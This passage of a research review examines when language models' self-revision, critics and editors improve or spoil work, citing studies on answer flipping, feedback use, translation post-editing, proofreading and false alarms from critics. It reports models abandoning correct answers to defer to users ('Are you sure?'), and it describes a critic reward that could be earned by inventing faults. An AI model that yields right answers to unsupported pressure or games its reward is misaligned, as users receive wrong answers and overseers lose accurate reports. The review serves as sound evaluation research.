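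Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned models on conversations in which a right answer stayed right, with four conversations for Llama and ten for the GPT models. The break rate on BoolQ fell to zero for all three models they trained, but the accuracy figures imply that Llama-3.1-8B then repaired only about 2% of its wrong answers, and GPT-3.5 about 6%. Most of the improvement therefore came from the models keeping nearly every answer, which is close to the do-nothing baseline.

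Longer tasks gave the models more ways to go wrong. In a simulated household with step-by-step chores, GPT-4o failed 77% of the chores on its second attempt that it had completed on its first. When told to put two pillows on a sofa, it first succeeded by carrying them one at a time. When it reconsidered, it tried to save time by picking up both at once, which the simulation did not allow.

### Challenges from a user

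A model may reasonably treat "you are wrong", or even "are you sure?", as evidence of a mistake, since people often object because they have noticed one. These tests therefore measure deference as well as the ability to check an answer.

In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026), at the technology company TELUS Digital, gave four models 200 mathematics and reasoning questions. After each first answer, they tried both challenges in separate conversations, without giving the model any further information.

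| Model | Right at first | Right answers spoiled by "Are you sure?" | Right answers spoiled by "You are wrong!" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 2 (1%) | 14 (8%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 72 (54%) | 30 (23%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 9 (7%) | 93 (71%) |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 6 (8%) | 14 (19%) |

The challenges also led models to correct some wrong answers, but never more than 18 for any model. GPT-5.2 corrected six after "Are you sure?" and Claude Sonnet 4.5 corrected 11 after "You are wrong!", far too few to make up for the right answers they spoiled. Overall ability does not explain the pattern, because GPT-5.2 and Claude began with almost the same score and reacted in opposite ways.

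GPT-5.2's result is puzzling because a mild question did more damage than a flat contradiction. Saadat and Nemzer suggest that different challenges trigger different conversational habits. They marked each reply only as right or wrong, so it's unclear how often the model argued for a new answer rather than just withdrawing the old one. Their overall robustness score doesn't help, because it gives one point for spoiling a right answer and one for repairing a wrong one. The score equals the average of the accuracies before and after the challenge.

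Small differences in wording can distort such tests. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) re-examines a benchmark in which one kind of challenge names a specific answer and another only expresses doubt. The two also come at different times, so comparing them directly mixes the effect of naming an answer with the effect of timing. The study therefore adds a version in which both challenges name an answer. It also varies the original challenge's demand for a "CONCISE response!!!", which could discourage a model from checking its work. *Who Flips?* (2026) gives the model an argument for another option and, in one version, tells the model that it wrote the argument itself in an earlier session. This helps separate the force of the argument from deference to a user.

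The direction of a change matters too, because a count of changed answers would treat a spoiled right answer the same as a corrected wrong one. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) gives an example of each. Claude Haiku 4.5 had to say whether the result of a small arithmetic program was smaller or larger than 93.5. It calculated 93 instead of 87, but still correctly answered "smaller". It kept that answer when the follow-up only asked for a final decision. When the user also claimed to be fairly confident that the answer was wrong, Haiku announced a recalculation, showed none and switched to "larger". In another conversation, Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed a wrong answer to the right one.

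In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) measured how much weight models give to advice. They asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city, then told it what another model had supposedly answered and how accurate that model was. They made up this other model so that they could set its answer and accuracy. In half of the conditions, they also hid Gemma's first answer from it.

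Gemma was much more likely to keep its first answer when that answer was visible. When the advice contradicted its first answer, Gemma switched 39% of the time with the answer visible and 85% with it hidden. With the answer visible and no advice, it never switched. A separate experiment with a trivially easy question ruled out simple copying, because the model usually rejected a wrong answer that the researchers had substituted for its own.

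Gemma still gave contradictory advice too much weight. Suppose it is 80% confident and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees. By Bayes' rule, which combines the two pieces of evidence, the probability that the first answer is right falls to

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.24 / 0.38, or about 63%,

so it should keep the answer. More generally, on a two-way choice it should switch only if its confidence is lower than the adviser's accuracy. With its first answer hidden, Gemma switched at much higher levels of confidence:

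| Adviser's stated accuracy | Should switch below this confidence | Switched more often than not below this confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

Gemma usually changed an answer in which it had 75% confidence when an adviser with 50% accuracy disagreed, although such an adviser is no better than a coin toss. Overall, contradictory advice moved Gemma's confidence about 2.6 times as far as it should have when the first answer was hidden, and about twice as far when it was visible. Advice that agreed with the model had roughly the right effect. Kumaran and colleagues found that GPT-4o and o1-preview also favored a first answer they could see. A reviser normally sees the draft, which should make it somewhat less likely to change the answer, but an unsupported criticism in the same request could still influence it too much.

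### Resistance to correct feedback

Other experiments found models that were too slow to change their answers. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models nearly ideal feedback on their wrong answers. GPT-4.1 mini, given the correct answer and a full solution where one existed, explained what had gone wrong without revealing the answer. The tested model then tried again, up to ten times. The five models tested included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended reasoning, and three versions of Llama.

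Accuracy rose quickly over the first two to four rounds, then levelled off below the score that full use of the feedback would have produced. On AIME 2024, a set of difficult competition problems, even the best models ended 15 to 25 points short. On multiple-choice questions, models often returned to the same one or two options after being told these were wrong. Jiang and colleagues used another model, o4-mini, to classify the errors Claude 3.7 still made after ten rounds. Depending on the test and version, 62.8% to 100% of these errors came from failing to use clear and accurate feedback. Human reviewers agreed with 96% of the classifications they checked.

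These percentages describe only the errors that survived ten rounds of help, which are bound to be the most stubborn. Some of what the researchers call resistance may also be inability. No model exceeded 20% on multiplication with made-up rules, and explaining a mistake may not be enough to teach the method. The researchers looked for other causes and found no clear link with the model's confidence, the familiarity of the subject or the length of the reasoning required. It helped to make the model produce 25 answers and discard those it had already tried, but this did not close the gap.

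The findings of *Feedback Friction* are compatible with those on user challenges, because the same model could give up right answers when someone merely objects and fail to fix wrong ones when someone explains the mistake. A model can abandon a right answer by producing any different one, but to use correct feedback it has to find the right answer. *Feedback Friction* sent back only wrong answers, so it could not show how often the same models would have spoiled right ones.

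### Where reconsidering helps

The best single clue to how revision will affect accuracy is whether the model can check an answer more easily than produce one. A SAT solution may take a long search to find, but anyone can test it by putting the values into each clause. Stav and colleagues looked for this pattern across BBEH's 23 kinds of task. They had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 rate each task from 1 to 100 for how easy its answers were to verify and how much reasoning it required, then compared the ratings with the average change in accuracy after revision.

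| Task | Ease of verification | Reasoning required | Change in accuracy (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zebra puzzles (logic grids) | 36 | 97 | +16.2 |
| Time arithmetic | 66 | 60 | +12.7 |
| Object counting | 70 | 34 | +10.1 |
| Geometric shapes | 32 | 90 | −2.1 |
| Sarcasm detection | 18 | 22 | −3.4 |
| Movie recommendation | 8 | 12 | −4.3 |

Gains rose with both ratings. The rank correlation (1 when two orderings match perfectly, 0 when they are unrelated) was 0.65 for ease of verification and 0.54 for reasoning. Starting accuracy had almost no correlation with the gains (0.05), so the pattern is not just due to harder tasks leaving more room to improve. The pattern was weaker for individual models, and the ratings leave much unexplained, as the results for zebra puzzles and geometric shapes show. At the low end of the table, a model reconsidering a film recommendation has little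 to check its answer against, so it is mostly choosing again.

A checkable answer does not help if the model responds to a challenge without checking. Saadat and Nemzer used questions with definite answers, many of which GPT-5.2 could have verified, but it still spoiled more than half of its right answers when asked "Are you sure?".

New information can help where the model's own review does not. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* also tested a version of Reflexion, missing from the averages, in which a model writes notes on its mistakes and tries again. This method lowered accuracy by 16.1 points on CommonSenseQA and 18.8 on GSM8K without outside tools, but raised it by 2.3 and 3.4 points with them.

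A specific complaint from a user can have a similar effect. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compared revisions of the same responses made with and without the user's feedback. On 1,000 naturalistic cases, the larger model resolved the user's complaint 89% of the time with the feedback and 70% without it. The smaller model's rates were 53% and 26%. Unlike "You are wrong!", this feedback identified a problem to fix, which the models often failed to find on their own.

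## Editors of prose and translations

Unlike a sum, which has one right answer, a sentence can have several good translations, and two editors who agree that a paragraph needs work may fix it differently. An editor can therefore make many changes that leave the text no better or worse, but each change risks introducing an error.

### Post-editing human translations

Post-editing means correcting a finished translation against the original text. *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation* (Marmonier, Bawden and Sagot, 2026) compares human and machine post-editors on the same drafts. It uses WMT24++, a dataset in which professionals translated 960 English passages into 54 languages and human editors then revised the translations. The passages, called segments, range from short sentences to paragraphs and come from news, literature, social media and transcribed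 speech.

Six open-weight models from the Qwen 3, Olmo 3 and Gemma 4 families received the same drafts, along with the whole English document and its draft translation. They were told to post-edit the translation "if necessary to improve its quality", so they could return a draft unchanged.

In drafts that had passed an automatic quality filter, the human editors changed 52.2% of the segments, and the models changed 87% to 99%. Marmonier and colleagues also give an average of 42.8% for human editors across the 54 languages, which would widen the gap. Both humans and models changed social media posts least. Humans edited 40.6% of these posts and 67.0% of the speech transcripts, while Gemma 4 31B, with reasoning switched on, edited 89.8% and 99.8%. So how often the model edited was somewhat related to what human editors thought necessary, or perhaps just to the length of the segments.

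The experiment tested an old idea in translation studies, that translations become less literal as people revise them. Marmonier and colleagues scored each draft's literalness with an index of six measures, such as how closely its words and grammar follow the English. Human editors were slightly more likely to change literal drafts than free, idiomatic ones. Every model was more likely to change the free ones, even though most of the models' edits made the text less literal.

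These tendencies are weak. The correlation between a draft's literalness and its chance of being changed was +0.03 for the human editors and between −0.07 and −0.11 for the models, so literalness explains at most about 1% of the variation. The cause of most of the models' edits is unclear. The instruction may be partly responsible, since it allowed the models to leave a draft unchanged but still called for a "post-edited translation" at the end.

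Changing a segment doesn't necessarily make it worse. On MetricX-24, an automatic error score from 0 (best) to 25, the unedited drafts averaged 3.02. Gemma 4 31B improved this to 2.90, or 2.76 with reasoning, although it left only 6% to 8% of drafts unchanged. All the other models made the score worse, by up to 2.7 points. The score favors the draft, however, because it compares each version with the human editor's final text, which was based on the draft. A sound rewording can therefore score worse.

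### Post-editing machine translations

*LangMark* (2025) presents a dataset for correcting machine translations, with 206,983 examples from the marketing documents of Smartsheet, a software company. Each consists of an English segment, a machine translation into one of seven languages and a professional linguist's corrected version. The translation system was tailored to Smartsheet, so its output was hard to improve. Eight models from 2024 each received 20 similar finished translations as examples and a reminder that the draft might need no changes.

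*LangMark* concludes that only GPT-4o improved on the unedited translation, but its scores show that four other models did so in some languages. The main score, chrF, measures how many short strings of characters a text shares with the linguist's version. On this score, GPT-4o beat the unedited text in six of the seven languages. Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Qwen2.5-72B each did so in four, sometimes by tiny margins, and Llama 3.1-70B did so only in Russian. Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini did so in none, and no model improved the Portuguese.

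The more selective models generally scored better. When GPT-4o changed a segment, the linguist had usually changed it too, though GPT-4o also missed many segments that needed work. Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught more of those but often changed segments that the linguist had kept, and it scored lower. Yet every model made fewer edits than the linguists did. Unlike the post-editors in Marmonier and colleagues' experiment, these models edited too little overall and still made needless changes.

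Whether an edit is an improvement can depend on the client's preferred terms. In one example, GPT-4o replaced *pannelli di controllo*, a correct Italian term for dashboards, with *dashboard*. The linguists could consult glossaries and style guides, while the models had only their 20 examples.

Models can also copy too much, as the NVIDIA editor did before reinforcement learning. In *Confident but Wrong*, Wijesiri, de Silva and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small models on professional corrections of machine translations from English into Sinhala. In a sample of 200 literary segments that all needed changes, Gemma 3 1B returned 71.5% unchanged. Only 4% of its outputs matched the human correction.

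The model's few edits made the translations worse overall. On the full literary test set, the unedited translations had a translation edit rate (TER) of 24.98, meaning that they needed about 25 word changes per 100 words to match the human version. After the model's revision, the rate rose to 25.85. Simply encouraging the model to edit more would probably have made the translations even worse.

The model's confidence did not separate good edits from bad ones. It gave an average probability of 0.81 to the words it changed correctly and 0.80 to the words it changed needlessly. When it copied a word from the draft, its average probability was 0.95 whether or not the human editor had kept that word.

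Wijesiri and colleagues then penalised the model for departing from the draft, raising the penalty step by step until the model copied the draft unchanged. On the literary texts, no moderate penalty beat both free editing and pure copying, as one should have if some of the model's edits were useful. On much poorer machine translations, where human editors mostly fixed real errors, free editing lowered TER from 59.19 to 56.89, and a moderate penalty lowered it to 55.21.

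Wijesiri and colleagues suspect that the model failed on literary texts because the human editors corrected similar passages in conflicting ways, which left it no rule to learn. The editors were free to make optional changes, and about half of the literary corrections were purely stylistic. Style alone doesn't explain the failure, though, because the model made useful edits to Wikipedia texts with almost the same share of stylistic corrections. Removing the stylistic examples from the literary training set did not help either.

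### Proofreading text without errors

In *CLFEC*, Kai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested models on proofreading Chinese professional writing about current affairs, finance, law and medicine. They planted language errors, factual errors or both in some paragraphs and kept others free of errors. They instructed the models to make as few changes as possible, leave doubtful cases alone and return an empty list if they found nothing wrong.

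They compared four ways of working. A model could proofread from the instructions alone, correct language first and then check facts with a search tool, do both in one pass with search, or work as an agent that had to list its planned checks before editing. The table shows the number of edits per 100 characters on the error-free paragraphs, where the ideal is zero.

| Model | Instructions alone | Two passes with search | One pass with search | Agent |
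| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.46 | 1.15 | 1.09 | 0.39 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.34 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.15 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

The average paragraph in the dataset has about 466 characters, so a rate of 0.33 means one or two needless edits per paragraph, and 1.15 means more than five. The models often justified these edits by calling the new wording "more formal" or "more standard".

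Kai and colleagues report that error-free paragraphs drew the most false corrections per sample, and suggest that models look for something to change to complete the task. They give no figures for this comparison, and their other results only partly support it. With instructions alone, GLM-4.7's edit rates and precision imply about 0.28 false corrections per 100 characters in paragraphs with both kinds of error, 0.33 in error-free paragraphs and 0.39 in those with only factual errors. These estimates count any correction that differs from the reference as false.

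With search, the models corrected far more factual errors but usually made more needless edits. The agent made the fewest needless edits with three of the four models. With DeepSeek, it also corrected more of the real errors than the single pass with search (70% versus 66%). With GLM-4.7, it corrected fewer (59% versus 69%), so some of the apparent restraint was a failure to make needed edits.

### Grammatical error correction

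Researchers who work on grammatical error correction have been dealing with needless edits for years. Their usual score, F0.5, combines precision (P), the share of a system's edits that are right, with recall (R), the share of real errors that it corrects:

F0.5 = 1.25 × P × R / (0.25 × P + R).

F0.5 gives precision more weight than recall. A system with 60% precision and 30% recall scores 0.50, while one with 30% precision and 60% recall scores 0.33. A system that never edits has zero recall, so it scores zero. But F0.5 is little use on text that contains no errors, where a system that makes one needless edit scores the same as one that makes fifty. Kai and colleagues avoid this problem by counting edits per 100 characters.

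**KEEP labels.** GECToR, which Omelianchuk and colleagues published in 2020, makes leaving a word alone an explicit choice. The system gives each word a label, such as KEEP, DELETE or REPLACE with a particular word, instead of rewriting the sentence. Users can add a fixed bonus to the probability of KEEP. If the model gives 50% to replacing a word and 45% to keeping it, a bonus of 10 percentage points changes the decision to KEEP. Another setting leaves the whole sentence alone unless the estimated probability of an error somewhere in it is high enough. Users can raise either setting without retraining the model, which tends to increase precision and reduce recall.

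**Voting on edits.** General language models have no KEEP label, but voting can have a similar effect. Goto, Sakai and Watanabe (2026) sample eight corrected versions of a sentence from one model, split each into individual edits, and apply only the edits that appear in at least a chosen number of versions (*Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction*). They expect real corrections to recur, because there are few ways to fix a missing article but many ways to polish a sentence.

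Here is an invented example with three outputs. The draft is "Yesterday I have visited my aunt, which lives in a big house near of the sea." The model returns:

1. Yesterday I visited my aunt, who resides in a big house near the sea.
2. Yesterday I visited my aunt, who lives in a large house near the sea.
3. Yesterday I visited my aunt, who lives in a large home near of the sea.

| Edit | Votes | Needed? |
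| --- | --- | --- |
| have visited → visited | 3 | Yes |
| which → who | 3 | Yes |
| near of → near | 2 | Yes |
| big → large | 2 | No |
| lives → resides | 1 | No |
| house → home | 1 | No |

The threshold determines which of these edits reach the final sentence:

| Votes required | Edits applied | Precision | Recall | F0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 6 | 50% | 100% | 0.56 |
| 2 | 4 | 75% | 100% | 0.79 |
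| 3 | 2 | 100% | 67% | 0.91 |

Requiring all three votes removes every needless edit. Choosing the best single output could not do this because each output contains at least one. But requiring all three votes also leaves "near of the sea" uncorrected, so the sentence with the highest F0.5 still has a mistake. This may be a poor result for someone learning English.

Goto and colleagues chose the threshold for each model and dataset using separate development texts. On CWEB-G, a collection of web text with few errors, the best threshold for all three general models was eight votes out of eight. Llama-3.1-8B's precision rose from 19.8% to 37.9% and its recall fell from 61.5% to 33.1%, so its F0.5 rose from 22.9 to 36.9 on a 100-point scale. A version of GECToR that they trained for comparison scored 46.9, with 56.1% precision and only 28.3% recall.

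On JFLEG, whose references also improve fluency, the chosen thresholds were between one and three votes, and F0.5 fell by about two points for two of the three models. Voting also can't remove a needless edit that the model makes nearly every time. In one of Goto and colleagues' examples, a change from the British spelling "travelling" to "traveling" remained at a threshold of four votes out of eight.

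**Undoing needless edits.** Park, Do and Lee argue in *Leveraging What's Overfixed* (2025) that low recall is a particular problem in education because students need to know about their mistakes. They told GPT-3.5 to find as many errors as it could, then trained a smaller model to undo the needless edits and fix the remaining errors. Some of the smaller model's training examples kept only the edits that matched the human correction and restored the original wording everywhere else.

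On BEA-19, a standard test set, the first step corrected 69.4% of errors with 51.9% precision. The second step raised precision to 78.0% and lowered recall only slightly, to 67.8%, so the smaller model removed many needless edits and few correct ones. The system did less well on the older CoNLL-14 test, where its F0.5 of 65.1 was below the 67.8 of the best small model in the comparison.

### When the reference is only one acceptable version

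All of these scores depend on a human reference, and a human edit doesn't prove that the draft was wrong. WMT24++ has only one human revision of each draft, so 52.2% is the share that one editor chose to change, and another might have chosen differently. But this probably doesn't explain the gap between humans and models. If a second editor also changed 52.2% of segments, chosen independently of the first editor's, the two together would have changed about 77% (1 − 0.478²), which is still less than the models' 87% or more.

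References made by editing a draft also favour that draft. In *LangMark*, the Smartsheet system's German translations scored 81.1 on chrF, while those from DeepL, a commercial translation service, scored 73.0. The Smartsheet system had the advantage of training on similar texts, but the linguists had also produced the references by editing its output. DeepL may have scored lower partly because some of its good translations used different words from the references.

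Some reference corrections are debatable. In the "travelling" example, a learner writes that students "can not get away from the sunshine", and the reference changes "away from" to "over". A system that keeps the learner's phrase loses recall, although the change is arguably a matter of interpretation.

Supposedly clean texts may contain errors. Kai and colleagues ran three commercial proofreading products on published professional writing, and their annotators confirmed an average of about four errors per 10,000 characters, or 0.04 per 100. The products miss many errors, so the true figure is higher. Even so, overlooked errors are unlikely to explain most of the edits to the error-free paragraphs, because the annotators had checked those paragraphs. When a model found a real error that the annotators had missed, they either added it to the reference or corrected it in both texts, and other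 test builders could do the same.

A more reliable way to find drafts that need no change is to have several editors mark only the errors that must be fixed, and select the drafts that none of them marks. Judges can then compare each draft with the reviser's version without knowing which is which, and may rate the two equally good. If the new version contains an error that must be fixed, the reviser has broken a good draft. The reviser has over-edited if the judges rate the versions equally good, and the number of changed words measures by how much.

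## Critics that report faults in good work

A critic doesn't edit the draft, but it can still cause a wrong answer by reporting a fault that isn't there (a false alarm). The critic flags a correct draft and gives a plausible reason, and the reviser then acts on the report.

*Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026) describes a case from olympiad mathematics. The draft's answer, 17, was correct and came from counting 17 sets of three points, each of which determines a circle. The critic objected that the 17 circles were not all different, citing the nine-point circle, which passes through nine special points of a triangle. The objection was wrong, but the reviser accepted it and changed the answer to 7.

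*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that models reviewing code make a similar mistake, often judging that correct programs violate their requirements. More elaborate instructions could make this worse and lead models to justify wrong verdicts with persuasive explanations.

The break rate that results from false alarms is the product of three shares:

break rate = right drafts flagged × flags acted on × changes that spoil the draft.

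*LEDGE* (Agarwal, Gangrade and colleagues, 2026) measured these steps in image generation, where a critic compares a picture with its description and an editing model carries out the critic's instructions. The critic requested edits to 65 of 888 correct pictures (7.3%). The editor acted on all 65 and spoiled 23 (35%), which gives a break rate of 2.6% of all 888.

### Comparing critics on the same drafts

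Tanveer had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite solve 100 olympiad problems with numerical answers, and it got 52 right. Three critics then reviewed the same solutions without seeing the correct answers. They were Gemini itself, the mid-sized open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, and Llama-3.1-8B, which could solve almost none of the problems. When a critic rejected a solution, Gemini received the criticism and revised the solution once.

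| Critic | Right drafts rejected (of 52) | Wrong drafts rejected (of 48) | Repaired | Spoiled | Right at the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | – | – | – | 52 |
| Gemini itself | 18 | 41 | 9 | 3 | 58 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1 | 27 | 12 | 0 | 64 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 52 |

Gemini found the most errors in its own work, but its six-point gain could have been due to chance. The 12-point gain with gpt-oss as the critic was unlikely to be due to chance, but the experiment was too small to show that the two critics led to different final accuracy.

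Gemini's reviews of its own work spoiled only three answers because Gemini returned the same answer after 15 of its 18 false alarms. The three answers it changed became wrong, since any change to a correct number makes it wrong. If it had changed its answer after all 18, it would have finished with 43 right answers, nine fewer than without a critic. The same critic could therefore do much more damage when paired with a reviser that changes its answers more readily.

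Tanveer concludes that a critic's capability clearly affects which drafts it rejects, but that its effect on how well the reviser repairs them is much less clear. Gemini rejected 17 correct drafts that gpt-oss accepted, while gpt-oss rejected no correct drafts that Gemini accepted. Of the answers Gemini changed, 12 of 24 became correct after criticism from gpt-oss, compared with 9 of 35 after its own criticism. The gap could be due to chance (p = 0.096) or to a real difference in the quality of the criticism.

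Capability may not explain the rejections either. The critics came from different model families, and the weakest raised no false alarms because it accepted almost everything. A usage limit cut off 16% of gpt-oss's reviews. Tanveer counted these as acceptances, which could have hidden some false alarms and lowered the number of errors found.

### When a critic is worse than none

Du, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Critic Can Hurt*, tested critics in automated machine learning, where software searches for the model settings that best predict something from a table of data. For each dataset, each search could test eight of 96 configurations. After each test, a language model critic assessed the results so far and chose the next configuration. A control search with no critic chose at random. Both searches kept the best configuration they found.

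With Llama-3.1-8B as the critic, the search did worse than the control on seven of eight datasets. The typical loss was about 0.03 in AUROC, while even good guidance could have added only about 0.005. On one dataset, the score was 0.68 instead of 0.93. In one run, the critic found a strong configuration in the first round, then praised it in every later round while proposing worse ones.

Stronger critics usually did less harm. A 14-billion-parameter critic scored within 0.012 of the control on all six datasets tested, though a 70-billion-parameter critic still scored below the control on five. The 8-billion-parameter critic's losses also nearly disappeared on three datasets when the search had 20 tests and 250 configurations. In five other settings, including forecasting and document retrieval, the same critic made little difference or helped slightly.

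Du and colleagues then took a search rule that worked well and deliberately corrupted some of its choices. Replacing choices with random ones lowered performance by less than 0.005, even when they did it in every round. Such errors are non-directional and leave the search no worse than the random control. Directional errors consistently steer the search away from good configurations. When the researchers substituted bad configurations, the search generally withstood this until it affected 60% to 90% of rounds.

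They derived a condition that a critic must meet to beat the control:

q(m − 1) > β.

Here q is the probability that the critic gives good guidance in a round, and m is the number of random choices that one such round is worth. The symbol β (beta) is the probability that the critic gives directional bad guidance, which makes the round worthless. Any other round is worth one random choice. The average value of a round is therefore

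qm + (1 − q − β) = 1 + q(m − 1) − β,

which exceeds 1, the value of a round without a critic, only if q(m − 1) is greater than β. If good guidance comes in 20% of rounds and is worth three random choices, q(m − 1) is 0.4, so the critic cannot help if it misdirects the search in 40% of rounds or more.

Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee a benefit. Suppose half of all configurations are perfect and half useless, q and β are both 0.3, and m is 3. The condition holds, since 0.6 is greater than 0.3. But a guided round finds a perfect configuration 46% of the time, compared with 50% for a random choice, because extra choices add little when a single choice already succeeds half the time.

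The result does not apply directly to revision. The search scored every configuration and kept the best, so a bad suggestion wasted only one test. A reviser that replaces a draft without comparing the two versions can turn a right answer into a wrong one through a single random error. Du and colleagues also took both the criticism and the next choice from one model response, so they could not separate their effects.

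### Why most flags can be false

Suppose a critic reviews 2,000 drafts, of which 1,900 (95%) are correct and 100 are wrong. If it flags 5% of the correct drafts and 80% of the wrong ones, it flags 95 correct drafts and 80 wrong ones, so 95 of its 175 flags, or 54%, are false.

With the same critic, the share of false flags depends heavily on how many drafts are right:

| Drafts that are right | False flags | Correct flags | Share of flags that are false |
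| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 50 | 800 | 6% |
| 80% | 80 | 320 | 20% |
| 95% | 95 | 80 | 54% |
| 99% | 99 | 16 | 86% |

When 95% of drafts are correct, a reviser that spoiled every falsely flagged draft would lower accuracy even if it repaired every wrong draft the critic found. If it repaired only half of those wrong drafts, accuracy would fall if it spoiled more than 42% of the falsely flagged ones. The critic's false-alarm rate would have to drop from 5% to about 0.5% for nine in ten of its flags to be correct.

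*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse et al., 2026) describes this problem at MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools. The company's automated evaluators check model responses for faults such as factual errors, excessive praise and mishandled safety concerns, and send flagged responses to human analysts. Over six months, the evaluators flagged about 140,000 of 2.5 million checks, and a second model confirmed only 6% of the flags.

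The second model could have been wrong too, but an audit of 2,482 synthetic test cases found an even higher share of false alarms, with only 24 of 4,002 flags correct, a precision of 0.6%. (For a critic, precision and recall refer to flags instead of edits.) With 21 evaluators checking each case, the false-alarm rate was only about 7.6% per check, but precision was still very low because real faults were extremely rare.

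The company changed some of the judging models and often required several runs of the same model to agree before raising a flag. It also rewrote many of the evaluators' instructions so that responses would fail only for clear or pervasive faults. Under the old instructions for detecting excessive praise, for example, a response could fail for containing three encouraging phrases, even when it gave the student specific corrections. After the changes, 43 of 88 flags were correct, a precision of 49%. These figures probably overstate the new system's performance, because the team tuned it on the same test cases and used a different procedure for the second audit.

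### Scoring critics on right and wrong work

A critic that flags everything gets full marks on a test that contains only faulty work. McAleese and colleagues tested CriticGPT, OpenAI's 2024 code critic, mainly on code with known bugs, so those results do not show how often it approves sound code. *CRITICTOOL* (Huang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) uses both error-free and faulty examples to test whether models detect mistakes in their use of software tools.

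*Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) scores a critic separately on right and wrong work, then combines the scores using their harmonic mean, 2RW/(R + W), where R is the share of right work the critic approves and W is the share of wrong work it flags. A critic that flags everything or approves everything scores zero, because R or W, respectively, is zero.

This score treats the two abilities as equally important, which they may not be in practice. In Tanveer's experiment, Gemini's reviews of its own work score 74% and gpt-oss's reviews score 71%, even though gpt-oss led to more right answers. Precision was 69% for Gemini and 96% for gpt-oss. If 95% of the drafts had been right and the critics had flagged right and wrong drafts at the same rates as in the experiment, precision would have been about 11% for Gemini and 61% for gpt-oss. The second figure is very rough because gpt-oss raised only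 one false alarm. A tester should therefore report R and W separately and calculate precision for the mix of right and wrong drafts the critic will review in practice.

False alarms may also be concentrated in a few tasks. *VerifierBench* (2026) tested model-written programs that check the work of AI agents. Between 88% and 96% of false rejections came from checkers that rejected every test case for their task, including the correct ones. Including correct examples in every task exposes these checkers.

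When a critic reports a fault in work that human graders accepted, the graders may have missed a real error. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) reviewed proofs that graders had accepted and models had rejected. Most rejections by GPT-5 mini and stronger models identified serious errors, but many by smaller models were unwarranted. McAleese and colleagues had people re-examine ChatGPT answers that a first rater had called flawless but in which CriticGPT reported a problem. The reviewers confirmed a serious problem in 24% of cases. Without the critic's help, second raters gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of answers first rated flawless.

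Simple answer-checking programs can also reject correct answers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) cites an audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% of which were correct. These were most often rejected because they differed from the reference answer in language, format or notation.

### Training critics to report no fault

CriticGPT was trained mainly to find bugs. Most of the code it saw contained bugs that contractors had inserted deliberately, which made it easier to judge whether a critique had found the real problem. Critics trained only on comparisons involving unaltered code performed much worse. The full system also generated several critiques and forced the model to quote passages of code to comment on, so it was unlikely to report no problems. McAleese and colleagues found that models that invented bugs more often also caught more real ones, and they could adjust the length of the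 critiques to favor either catching more real bugs or inventing fewer.

For *LEDGE*, Agarwal and colleagues taught a critic to leave correct images alone. Their training set had 1,339 faulty images, each with a list of the necessary edits, and 191 correct images labelled KEEP, which they repeated to give them more weight. They then chose the version that diagnosed the most faults exactly from those that requested edits to no more than 10% of correct images in a separate set.

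Training reduced unnecessary edit requests from 22.0% to 6.5% of correct images and raised the share of exact diagnoses from 33.3% to 70.8%. The drop in edit requests was partly due to a high starting rate, since the untrained model had requested edits to only 7.3% of correct images when it used a simpler response format. Compared with the untrained model using that simpler format, the trained critic helped the same editor make more repairs (420, up from 226) and spoil fewer images (18, down from 23).

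A critic can also learn to give the right verdict for an invented reason. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a critic to score proofs 0, 0.5 or 1 and rewarded it more the closer its score was to an expert's. This reward encourages the critic to give sound proofs full marks, but on a flawed proof the critic can earn the full reward by matching the expert's score while reporting a fault that doesn't exist.

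Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second model to rate whether the faults the critic reported existed and justified its score, and they multiplied the critic's reward by that rating. The average rating rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the critic's scores remained as accurate as before. This is somewhat weak evidence that the critic stopped inventing faults, because the second model's ratings were used both to train the critic and to measure its improvement.

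OpenAI's later code reviewer puts precision ahead of recall. Trębacz and colleagues say that a finding is worth reporting when its expected benefit exceeds its expected cost:

P × saving − checking cost − (1 − P) × false-alarm cost > 0,

where P is the probability that the finding is correct. Suppose a real bug would cost a programmer 60 minutes later, checking the report takes five minutes, and a false alarm wastes another ten. The reviewer should report the bug if P is above about 21%. With the same checking cost, it should never report a typo that would save only one minute.

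Trębacz and colleagues accept more false alarms from the automated critics they use to train code-writing models, because catching as many mistakes as possible matters more there. They warn against using the same critic for both jobs, partly because a model trained to satisfy an over-sensitive critic may learn to write overly cautious code.

### The case against quiet critics

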